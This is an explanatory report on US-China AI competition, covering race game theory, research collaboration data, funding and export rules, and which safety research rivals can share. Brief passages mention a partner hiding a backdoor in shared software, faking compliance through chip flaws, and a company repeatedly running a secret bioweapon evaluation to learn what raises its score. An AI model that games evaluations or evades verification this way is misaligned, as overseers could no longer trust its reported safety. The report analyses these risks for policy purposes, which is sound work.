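Rivals may fail to cooperate for two different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but will go after a hare if he expects to hunt alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to describe rival states.

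*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because the dangers are so great that each state would rather not race if the other didn't. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 5 if neither races and between 0 and 3 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

How much trust cooperation requires depends on these payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, give a general rule for companies. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. Cooperation is worthwhile if

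*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where the company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. Take *a* = 5, *b* = 0 and *c* = 3 from the table above, and suppose that *d* is 1. The company should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so. If *d* is 2, it needs a probability above one-half. But if defecting alone is worth 6 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough.

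Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation. They call them high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Suppose two companies are considering whether to exchange reports about criminals who misuse their models. Each is more likely to send reports if:

- it expects to receive some in return (high trust);
- both companies can stop more attacks as a result (shared upside);
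- it loses little if the other stays silent (low exposure);
- it would gain little by staying silent itself (low advantage);
- both would suffer if neither shared anything (shared downside).

Customers, courts and regulators can change these incentives. The American nuclear industry has a body that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and observers generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body is backed by a government regulator that can impose penalties. Repeated dealings between companies also encourage sharing, since a company that withholds a warning may not receive one later.

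Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends largely on how dangerous the racers think it is. A government that sees little risk in racing may regard winning alone as the best result, while one that fears losing control of the technology may prefer mutual restraint. The race can then be a prisoner's dilemma for one side and a stag hunt for the other. Credible evidence of danger might bring their views closer, which is a reason to share it even with a distrusted rival. Evidence alone would not be enough to ensure restraint, because a state in a stag hunt will still race if it expects the other to.

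### Do fewer players make agreement easier?

If only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, they should find it easier to reach an agreement and keep it. Suppose a company thinks that each of its rivals has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, and that a single defection would ruin the agreement. The chance of success is then 90% with one rival, 66% with four, and 39% with nine. A company that requires a chance above 50% would join with four rivals but not with nine.

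Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find another advantage of having fewer firms in the race. They study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. Mergers help in some circumstances.

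But this result, like the one about the number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, describes how competitors behave without an agreement. It does not show that competitors will reach one when there are few of them. The missile race had only two main competitors, and the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot sustain a safe pace when they consider the risk low. Two bitter enemies may find it harder to agree than five companies that trust each other and can check what the others are doing.

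If three leading companies agreed to slow down, they would lose their lead to any follower that did not join. The followers are only months behind, so the agreement would have to include more companies than those at the very front. An agreement to exchange warnings depends less on every company joining. If three companies tell each other about a new kind of attack, all three are better protected even if a fourth stays silent.

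A small group can also agree on something that benefits its members and harms everyone else. Askell and colleagues distinguish a promise to maintain safety standards from a promise to stop competing. Antitrust law exists to prevent the second kind of promise when it harms consumers. Having only a few leading companies therefore helps more with sharing warnings than with limiting the race itself.

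### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity, and there is no way to convert a three-month lead on a benchmark into a number such as 0.3. The safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6 show the direction of an effect, not its size in the real world. Other models also depend on assumed numbers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which considers whether two countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest, sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85.

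Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Some precautions do, but others, such as training an AI system on human ratings, improve the product, so a developer can adopt them without an agreement with its rivals. Many of the models also assume that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and that being first is not always an advantage because followers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

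The players are also simpler than real ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as one between two identical players, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved. A government may forbid a company to warn a foreign competitor, even if the company wants to. Cooperation also comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues note that a company may break an agreement unintentionally, or do something that others can't clearly classify as keeping or breaking it.

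Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out the decision to share, which is perhaps the most important omission for this subject. They fix in advance what each state knows, and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. In the worked example above, sharing simply cuts the leader's lead by a quarter, but a real company can decide what to put in a warning, whom to send it to and when.

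## Are researchers in rival countries still working together?

American and Chinese researchers still write many AI papers together, though fewer than one would expect given the size of their research communities. Governments have added or proposed new barriers to joint work. The leading companies now publish so little about their best models that academics in either country have less to study.

### Joint papers

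Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, and this includes work on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on American safety papers, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety research had no foreign co-authors.

China's lead over Britain may simply reflect how many AI researchers it has. To separate closeness from size, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, estimated how many papers two countries would write together if researchers chose foreign partners at random. They collected almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and counted the joint papers of each pair of countries in each year. They then modelled random networks in which every country had,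 on average, as many foreign collaborations and partner countries as it did in reality. A z-score compares the two:

*z* = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number varies from one random network to the next. Suppose two countries have 1,000 joint papers on average in the random networks, with a standard deviation of 100. If they wrote 800 together, *z* is −2, and their tie is weaker than expected by chance. The researchers call a tie significant if its average *z* over five years is above 2.

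By this measure, research ties between the United States and China have been weakening since the 2000s. Their joint papers increased, but by less than their total output would predict. They also cited each other less than expected. Two other ways of building the random networks gave similar results. These results are consistent with Bucknall and colleagues, because the expected number of joint papers is very high for the world's two largest producers of AI research, and they can write more than any other pair and still fall well short of it.

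A random network doesn't account for distance, language or government, so the shortfall in a single year is weak evidence about politics. The trend is more informative because the distance between the two countries has not changed. But the trend began long before the American chip controls of 2022, so the current AI race cannot have started it.

There is less evidence from later years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites an older count, in which the two countries' joint AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic had closed many borders by then, so politics may not be the main reason for the slowdown.

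*The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found no clear rise or fall in the yearly number of joint papers among the United States, China and the EU. This figure combines three partnerships, so a rise in European work with China could hide a fall in American work with China. Together, the studies suggest that growth in joint research has slowed or stopped, but that the collaboration is far from ending.

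Some other countries have ties to both communities. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had done the opposite. Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands had moved closer to both. A French researcher may therefore be able to pass on a finding that an American and a Chinese researcher would hesitate to discuss directly.

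Leadership of joint teams has also shifted toward China. *China Is Closing in on the U.S. in Leading International Science* (SCCEI China Briefs, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly six million papers from all sciences, each with authors in two countries. The researchers used machine learning to identify who had conceived, designed or supervised the work. In teams from China and the United States, the share of these leaders who worked in China rose from 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. The researchers project that China will draw level with the United States in leading international AI teams before 2030, mainly because of its number of scientists. They project that an individual scientist in China will remain less likely to lead than one in the United States until after 2087.

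American researchers may be missing some of what their Chinese colleagues find. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers cite American work far more than the reverse, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Yet 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 had an author in China and 46 had one in the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. American researchers who neither work with Chinese colleagues nor read their papers could spend months on a safety problem that has already been solved in China.

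### Who moves where

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved a year ago and 11 move now, so roughly half of the fall happened in the last year.

The mobility data that Stanford HAI presents measure net flow into the United States, which is arrivals minus departures, so the figure can fall because fewer people come or because more leave. It peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These are twelve-month averages. If they are averages of monthly numbers, which seems likely because they include fractions, the United States gained about 3,900 people at the peak and about 310 in 2025. Even the larger gain is small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the country.

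The figures also contain little information about China, because they come from the data company Zeki, which identifies people outside China by their papers, data and models. A researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston may therefore not be counted as an arrival. The figures show that the United States attracts far fewer AI researchers than it did, but not how many of those no longer coming are Chinese.

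A study by the think tank Carnegie China found that the share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Chinese researchers have increasingly chosen to stay in China.

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved from the United States to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). American laboratories therefore have many more people who know the other country's research community from the inside than Chinese laboratories do. If fewer Chinese researchers come, the United States will gradually lose people who would know whom to call in China about a worrying result.

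### Visas and research money

The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants over the past two years. The number of Chinese students in the United States has also fallen steadily (Chen, 2026, *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*), and some of the students who no longer come would have gone on to co-author papers with American researchers.

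American funding rules may soon become much stricter. The Wolf Amendment already limits the use of NASA grants for bilateral work with China. On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget and 41 grantmaking agencies proposed a rule that would extend this limit to all federal awards, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. It would apply to research, technical assistance, travel and the share of a university's overheads that supports such work. The restricted partners would include organisations owned or controlled by a country covered by the rule, and organisations affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services. Since the state runs most Chinese universities, the first category could include a large part of Chinese academic research.

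The same proposal would give political appointees more power over grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), they would have to use their own judgement instead of deferring to peer review, in which other scientists assess an application. An appointee who distrusted foreign partners could then reject a project that reviewers had praised.

Song (2026) reports in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* that the public sent in nearly 500,000 comments on the proposal. A physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson explained how such a rule would have held back that work. OMB wanted to finish the rule by October 1, but Congress passed a law that prevents it from doing so before December 12. McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that the rule was still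 a proposal on December 7.

Some members of Congress want a more specific ban. In May 2026 they introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would bar researchers from using federal funds for work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. The ban would cover co-authored papers, data sharing and joint supervision of students, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and opposes the bill, but this description comes from the American journal Science.

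Neither proposal was in force by early December 2026, so neither explains past trends, but they may still affect current decisions. A professor planning a five-year project has reason to avoid a Chinese partner if the next grant might not allow one. Companies can pay for research themselves, so the burden would fall mostly on universities, which produce about half of American AI papers.

### The NeurIPS dispute

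In March 2026 a mistake about sanctions nearly cut many Chinese researchers off from NeurIPS, the best attended of the major AI conferences. On March 23 the conference published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Under its rules, the NeurIPS Foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a government database that listed dozens of Chinese entities, including large telecom firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

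Chinese organisations responded within days. The China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. The association and the China Computer Federation withdrew travel funding for Chinese scientists and called for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Some scientists also turned down invitations to help oversee peer review.

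NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explaining that it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. It had meant to apply a rule based on a narrower sanctions list, in line with other international conferences. The organising committee for the December meeting still included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

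The Wire China reported in April that the fallout continued after the correction. A scientist who has lost travel money or refused a reviewing post may not return that year, even if organisers fix a web link quickly. Chinese organisations, not NeurIPS, withdrew the travel funding, which shows that China restricts contact too. The dispute also shows that a law can have a wider effect than lawmakers intended when cautious organisations interpret it.

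### When knowledge counts as an export

Academics often have to make similar judgements themselves. Bucknall and colleagues explain that universities and governments may ask academics to check a partner's name and institution against sanctions lists, look for military links and consider how others could misuse the results. They may also have to consult the Commerce Control List, which names items subject to American export controls, such as some encryption software.

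These controls can apply even if nothing crosses a border. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to that colleague's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Research that is already public, or that scientists intend to publish without restrictions, is generally exempt.

The exemption from the export rules protects most university work on AI, but it does not cover what a company keeps to itself, so the rules matter more when companies are secretive. For example, a company engineer who wants to explain an unpublished safety method to a Chinese colleague might reveal details of a controlled technology. The engineer would need a lawyer to find out, and may decide that the conversation isn't worth the trouble.

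Another weakness, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that the usual checks cover who the partner is and the broad subject of the work, but rarely the details of the technology. Researchers can pass every check and still not know whether their project would help a rival build more capable AI.

### How much comes from rivalry?

Research ties would probably have weakened somewhat even without political rivalry. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) compares 20 fields and finds that the share of China's papers with international co-authors fell in every one of them between 2018 and 2022. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology, 11.5 in neuroscience and only 2.7 in engineering. If security policy aimed at particular fields were the main cause, the share would probably have fallen more in engineering than in psychology.

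The growth of research within China better explains this pattern. Suppose Chinese researchers write 100 papers in a field, 25 of them with foreign partners. A few years later they write 200, 40 of them with foreign partners. International work has grown by 60%, but its share has fallen from 25% to 20%. The share falls without anyone ending a partnership, because Chinese researchers have more colleagues to choose from at home.

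This comparison does not rule out politics, because some policies affected many fields at once. From 2018 to 2022, the US government investigated researchers with Chinese ties for suspected foreign interference and intellectual property theft under the China Initiative. Reading about these investigations might have made a psychologist as wary as an engineer. The pandemic also affected every field during the same period.

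Growth within China cannot easily explain the results of Gallo and colleagues, however. Their random networks keep each country's total number of foreign collaborations the same, so a general turn towards domestic partners would not by itself make the tie between China and the United States look weak. Researchers in the two countries have become less likely to choose each other, perhaps because of politics or because researchers in many other countries have become attractive partners for both.

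Language tools may be another cause. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined 76,338 papers in the journal PLOS ONE by authors who were not native English speakers. The odds that such a paper had an English-speaking co-author were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2019. If half of these papers had one in 2019, for example, about 39% would have one in 2025. The share recovered somewhat in 2022, then fell sharply from 2023, just after chatbots that could correct a scientist's English became widely available. The timing is only weak evidence that chatbots caused the fall, but some authors may have needed a foreign colleague mainly to help with the English.

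A stronger test of the China Initiative would compare American scientists who had co-authors in China with similar Americans whose co-authors were in other countries, from before 2018 until after the investigations began. The pandemic and chatbots affected both groups, so if only the scientists with Chinese co-authors lost partners or produced less, the investigations would be a likely reason. The result might not apply to AI, because biologists often depend on government grants and shared samples, while many AI researchers can move to a company or exchange code online.

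### What companies no longer publish

Even two academics who face none of these barriers can't study how the leading models were made. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source code as came without their training code.

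The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their models, including the training data, compute, capabilities and risks. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, as Lynch reports, and the most capable models often came with the least information. The drop may overstate how much any one company has changed, because the average can also fall when researchers add secretive companies or ask harder questions. But the missing training code also suggests that companies are sharing less.

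Companies also produce fewer of the most-cited AI papers on their own. Stanford HAI classed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2022 as industry work, but only six of the 100 from 2024. It counted papers that companies wrote with universities separately, and Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The 2024 figure may change as citations build up.

Outside researchers can query a closed model or download an open-weight one, but they can't repeat an experiment without the training data and code. Suppose a company announces that a new training method makes its model half as likely to deceive users. Outsiders can check how often the finished model deceives people, but they can't tell whether the new method is the reason, because the company may have changed the data at the same time. Other developers then don't know whether adopting the method would make their own models safer.

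Rivalry between states is probably not the main cause of this secrecy. A company that wants to keep a method from its closest American competitor has to keep it from everyone else too. It may also fear lawsuits over its training data, or that criminals could use what it publishes. National rivalry gives it another reason for secrecy, and one that sounds respectable in public.

The race can also limit researchers' access to models from their own country. An American professor can download the weights of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and study what happens inside it, but can use the best models from American companies only on those companies' terms.

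## Which safety research can rivals do together?

Rivals can most safely work together on ways to check claims about AI systems and on common procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They risk much more by jointly testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues reached these conclusions by asking what could go wrong in four areas of safety research.

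### Four ways cooperation can go wrong

Joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. A government that wanted sole access to a new capability would count that as a loss. Others may think the capability is too dangerous for anyone to have, but in that case the research may be unwise even without a foreign partner.

Joint research may also help one rival more than the other. This risk is greatest for the leader, because a partner who is behind can learn techniques the leader already knows, or use the leader's chips and data for other purposes.

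Some projects involve secrets from outside AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know how the grid's computers work and where they are weak, which few governments would tell a rival.

Finally, a partner may join a project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor, a secret means of access, in software both sides will use.

### How the four areas compare

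Bucknall and colleagues rated each area on each of these risks:

| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
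| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and each covers a broad area. For example, a test for political bias and a test for knowledge of nerve gas fall in the same row, which may be why no rating is higher than moderate. The researchers did not try to rate the benefits of cooperation.

Verification methods let someone confirm a claim about an AI system or its chips, such as how much compute a company used to train a model. Confirming what a developer has already said does little to improve the model. Rivals can also agree in advance on what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

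Most of the remaining risk comes from the equipment. Engineers who build a check into a chip may need to know a lot about how the chip works, and inspectors who count chips in a data centre will also see its security systems. A partner could also add a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Working together also helps because each side is more likely to trust a method it helped to build.

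A protocol is a written procedure or a set of good practices, and companies in both countries already have some. Several American developers have published safety frameworks, and a Chinese government think tank has persuaded 17 companies to sign a list of safety commitments. Protocols mostly contain what experts already know, so sharing them reveals little. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on general standards for protecting model weights, without describing their own defences.

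The main danger with protocols is that states and companies try to write their own interests into international standards. Chinese companies, for instance, pushed telecommunications standards through a UN agency, and China could then impose them on foreign firms. Bucknall and colleagues consider this an exception. A more common problem may be that neither side learns anything new from a document containing only what both already know, though it can still lead careless companies to do what careful ones already do.

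Infrastructure covers the tools of safety research, from testing software to computing clusters. Partners who build a cluster for safety experiments could use it to train a dangerous model, although each would be more likely to notice what the other was doing. They might also have to reveal details of the national systems the cluster connects to. Testing software is much easier to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot can run many different tests, and neither contains anything secret.

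Evaluations measure a model without improving it, but the work behind them can help people make models more capable. To learn how much harm a model could do, testers need techniques that draw out its full abilities, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. The tests themselves can also be misused. An engineer who wanted a model to help with weapons could use a test of that ability to see which changes worked.

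### Checking a claim without seeing the weights

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to prove to an American inspector that its model gave a certain answer, without showing anyone the model's weights. A very small model can illustrate how this can work. It has two secret weights, 3 and 5, and it multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results.

The developer begins by publishing 2³ = 8 and 2⁵ = 32, which commit it to those weights. The inspector sends the inputs 4 and 1, and the developer reports an output of 17. The inspector then raises each published number to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results:

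8⁴ × 32¹ = 131,072 = 2¹⁷

The exponent matches the reported output, so the answer came from the committed weights. If the developer had reported 18, the inspector would have compared 131,072 with 2¹⁸ (262,144) and seen that the report was false.

This version is not secure, because anyone can see that 8 is 2³. Real schemes use very large numbers, keep only the remainder after a division, and mix in random values, which makes it practically impossible to work back to the weights. The outputs can also reveal the weights. In this example, two well-chosen questions would be enough to calculate both weights.

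Cryptographers solve this second problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that an agreed program counted 950 refusals when the committed model received 1,000 dangerous requests, without showing the inspector the weights or the answers.

The proof doesn't show whether the 1,000 requests were a good test. The company could also give its customers a different model, so the inspector would need proofs from the live service as well. Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the model, which makes them hard to use with the largest systems.

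Still, this is a nearly ideal subject for rivals. The mathematics is public, both sides can inspect the software that checks the proofs, and neither has to hand over a model to develop it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong urges Chinese and American scientists to work out together how to make independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets.

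### When the questions are secret

Suppose American biologists have written 200 questions to test whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The questions focus on steps where published instructions tend to fail, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. A Chinese company wants to know how its newest model does on the test.

The biologists cannot send the company the questions, which amount to a list of the problems a weapons programme would have to solve, or the marking guide, which contains the solutions. They also cannot type the questions into the company's chat service, because its servers would record them. The company will not send its unreleased weights to an American laboratory either.

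The biologists and the company might use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The biologists load the questions and the company loads its model's weights, both encrypted. The computer runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the score, say 140 out of 200. Early trials suggest such a system can keep test data private, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

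But the company can't tell whether the questions were fair, or how dangerous a score of 140 is, without trusting the people who wrote the test. It also has to trust the chip, which an American company may well have designed. The score is a risk for the biologists, because a company that can repeat the test as often as it likes can add laboratory manuals to the training data, watch the score rise to 160, and learn what makes a model more useful to a weapon-maker. The biologists could allow only one or two attempts, but then an honest company could not use the test to check whether its new safeguards worked.

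Tests for chemical and nuclear dangers raise the same difficulties, as do many hacking tests. Rivals can more easily share tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements. They also have good reason to share tests in different languages, because a team that works only in English may miss failures in Chinese. For the most dangerous subjects, they could use the same testing software but write their questions separately.

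### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union shared safety technology even though they had far more reason to fear each other than the United States and China do now. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, without needing a joint laboratory. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from this case that earlier contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation.

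The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better example of rivals doing research together. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for years because they disagreed about how to check compliance. Successive American presidents maintained that remote instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The United States wanted to use a method called Corrtex, which measures a bomb's power by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. The Soviet Union preferred to measure the seismic waves that travel through the ground.

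In 1987 senior scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the matter by trying out the methods. Each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while both teams measured the explosion.

Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a nuclear test on August 17, 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, for another in September. According to a statement from the day of the Nevada test (Reagan Library, 1988), the scientists would also discuss the results of both tests. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the measuring equipment, as the site's manager explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets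 let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore a hole to American specifications.

Once the scientists had compared the methods in the experiment, the governments could agree on rules for checking the treaty, which came into force in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures. Both sides date the cooperation between their weapons scientists from the experiment, though participants may remember such a project too fondly.

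Several things made the joint work between American and Soviet scientists possible. Relations had improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The treaty already existed, so the scientists had a narrow question to answer. They could measure the force of an explosion without learning everything about the bomb. An independent American team had also shown that visits were feasible by setting off three chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk with Soviet colleagues in September 1987.

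### Where the comparison with AI fails

The early locks on nuclear bombs were separate enough from the bombs that an engineer could explain the lock without explaining the bomb. Many AI safeguards, however, are in the same weights that give a model its abilities, so a developer who explains how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests may also have to explain how it trains models in general.

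The 1988 experiment measured one quantity, the force of an explosion, in a unit that everybody accepted. Nobody has an equivalent unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Foreign scientists can also detect the tremor from an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no comparable signal.

Another difference is that the American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and could invite each other to measure them, while companies own the leading AI models. A government that wanted a similar experiment would first need the companies' consent or a law that compelled them. The United States and China also have no treaty limiting frontier models, so scientists have no agreed limits to design checks for.

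China's nuclear cooperation with the United States is a more discouraging precedent. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to the field and was eager to learn, while the United States was far ahead and eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. In AI, the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States has more to lose by teaching China.

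The two countries also jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing a decade ago. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Experts still met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026. Personal trust can evidently keep experts talking after governments lose interest, but it cannot sustain the official programme that the talks were meant to support.

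### What scientists from both sides have agreed on

AI researchers hold their own unofficial talks. In October 2023, two prominent Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group has met five times, and its requests have become more specific.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing in March, calls for rules to enforce red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, calls for emergency preparedness and independent audits. It also asks states to support independent research on verification, an area that Bucknall and colleagues also favour. Participants at IDAIS's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai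 added a call for research on systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the World AI Conference.

The London meeting of April 2026 dealt with criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries. In its statement, which the Tsinghua University institute AIR published in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predict that people with very few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They want leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and to coordinate on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist cannot simply buy the parts of a virus.

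These scientists strongly favour cooperation, but they do not propose that the United States and China test models for these dangers together. They think each leading country should build its own capacity to run these tests, which are the most sensitive, and coordinate with the others. Their caution fits the ratings in the table.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, involves more companies and governments. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first version in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Scientists from 13 countries met in May 2026 for the second version. The contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

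*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for work that competitors can share at little risk, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus sharing information on aviation safety. Its examples include agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk and devices in chips that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without exposing its secrets. A companion report goes beyond research and sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

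The contributors did not speak for their employers. They included two people from the Chinese government think tank behind the 17 companies' commitments, but nobody from a US government agency. Scientists who travel to such meetings tend to favour cooperation already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the US or Chinese government would accept.

The clearest joint products of 2025 and 2026 are documents. They include the two versions of the Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser. Yao, Zhang and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng are among the report's authors. Bucknall and colleagues class such reviews as protocols because they bring together existing knowledge. Such reviews can help two governments start from the same facts, but they are much smaller undertakings than the drilling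 and measuring of 1988. In a comparable AI project, American and Chinese engineers might build a zero-knowledge check together and try it on one model from each country.

### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

Some critics argue that nobody can separate safety research from research that makes AI more powerful, and training on human feedback has served both purposes. RAND suggests that the United States might therefore do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on procedures for managing risks and reporting incidents.

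The critics are right about research that makes AI agents more dependable, and the Singapore Consensus contains some evidence for their objection. Casper and Mindermann write that sharing research often benefits every party, with little or no competitive disadvantage. But they also describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. A method for making agents dependable would remove that obstacle, and a company that learned the method from a rival could sell agents to hospitals and banks that would not have trusted them before.

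The concern that safety research also makes models more capable applies less to verification, since proving that a model got a certain score does not raise the score. Some safety methods even make a model less capable. The signatories in London want developers to publish software that filters dangerous biology out of training data, so that a model never learns it. A detailed list of what to remove is also a guide to what is dangerous, but developers could share the software and their results while keeping the most sensitive parts of the list private.

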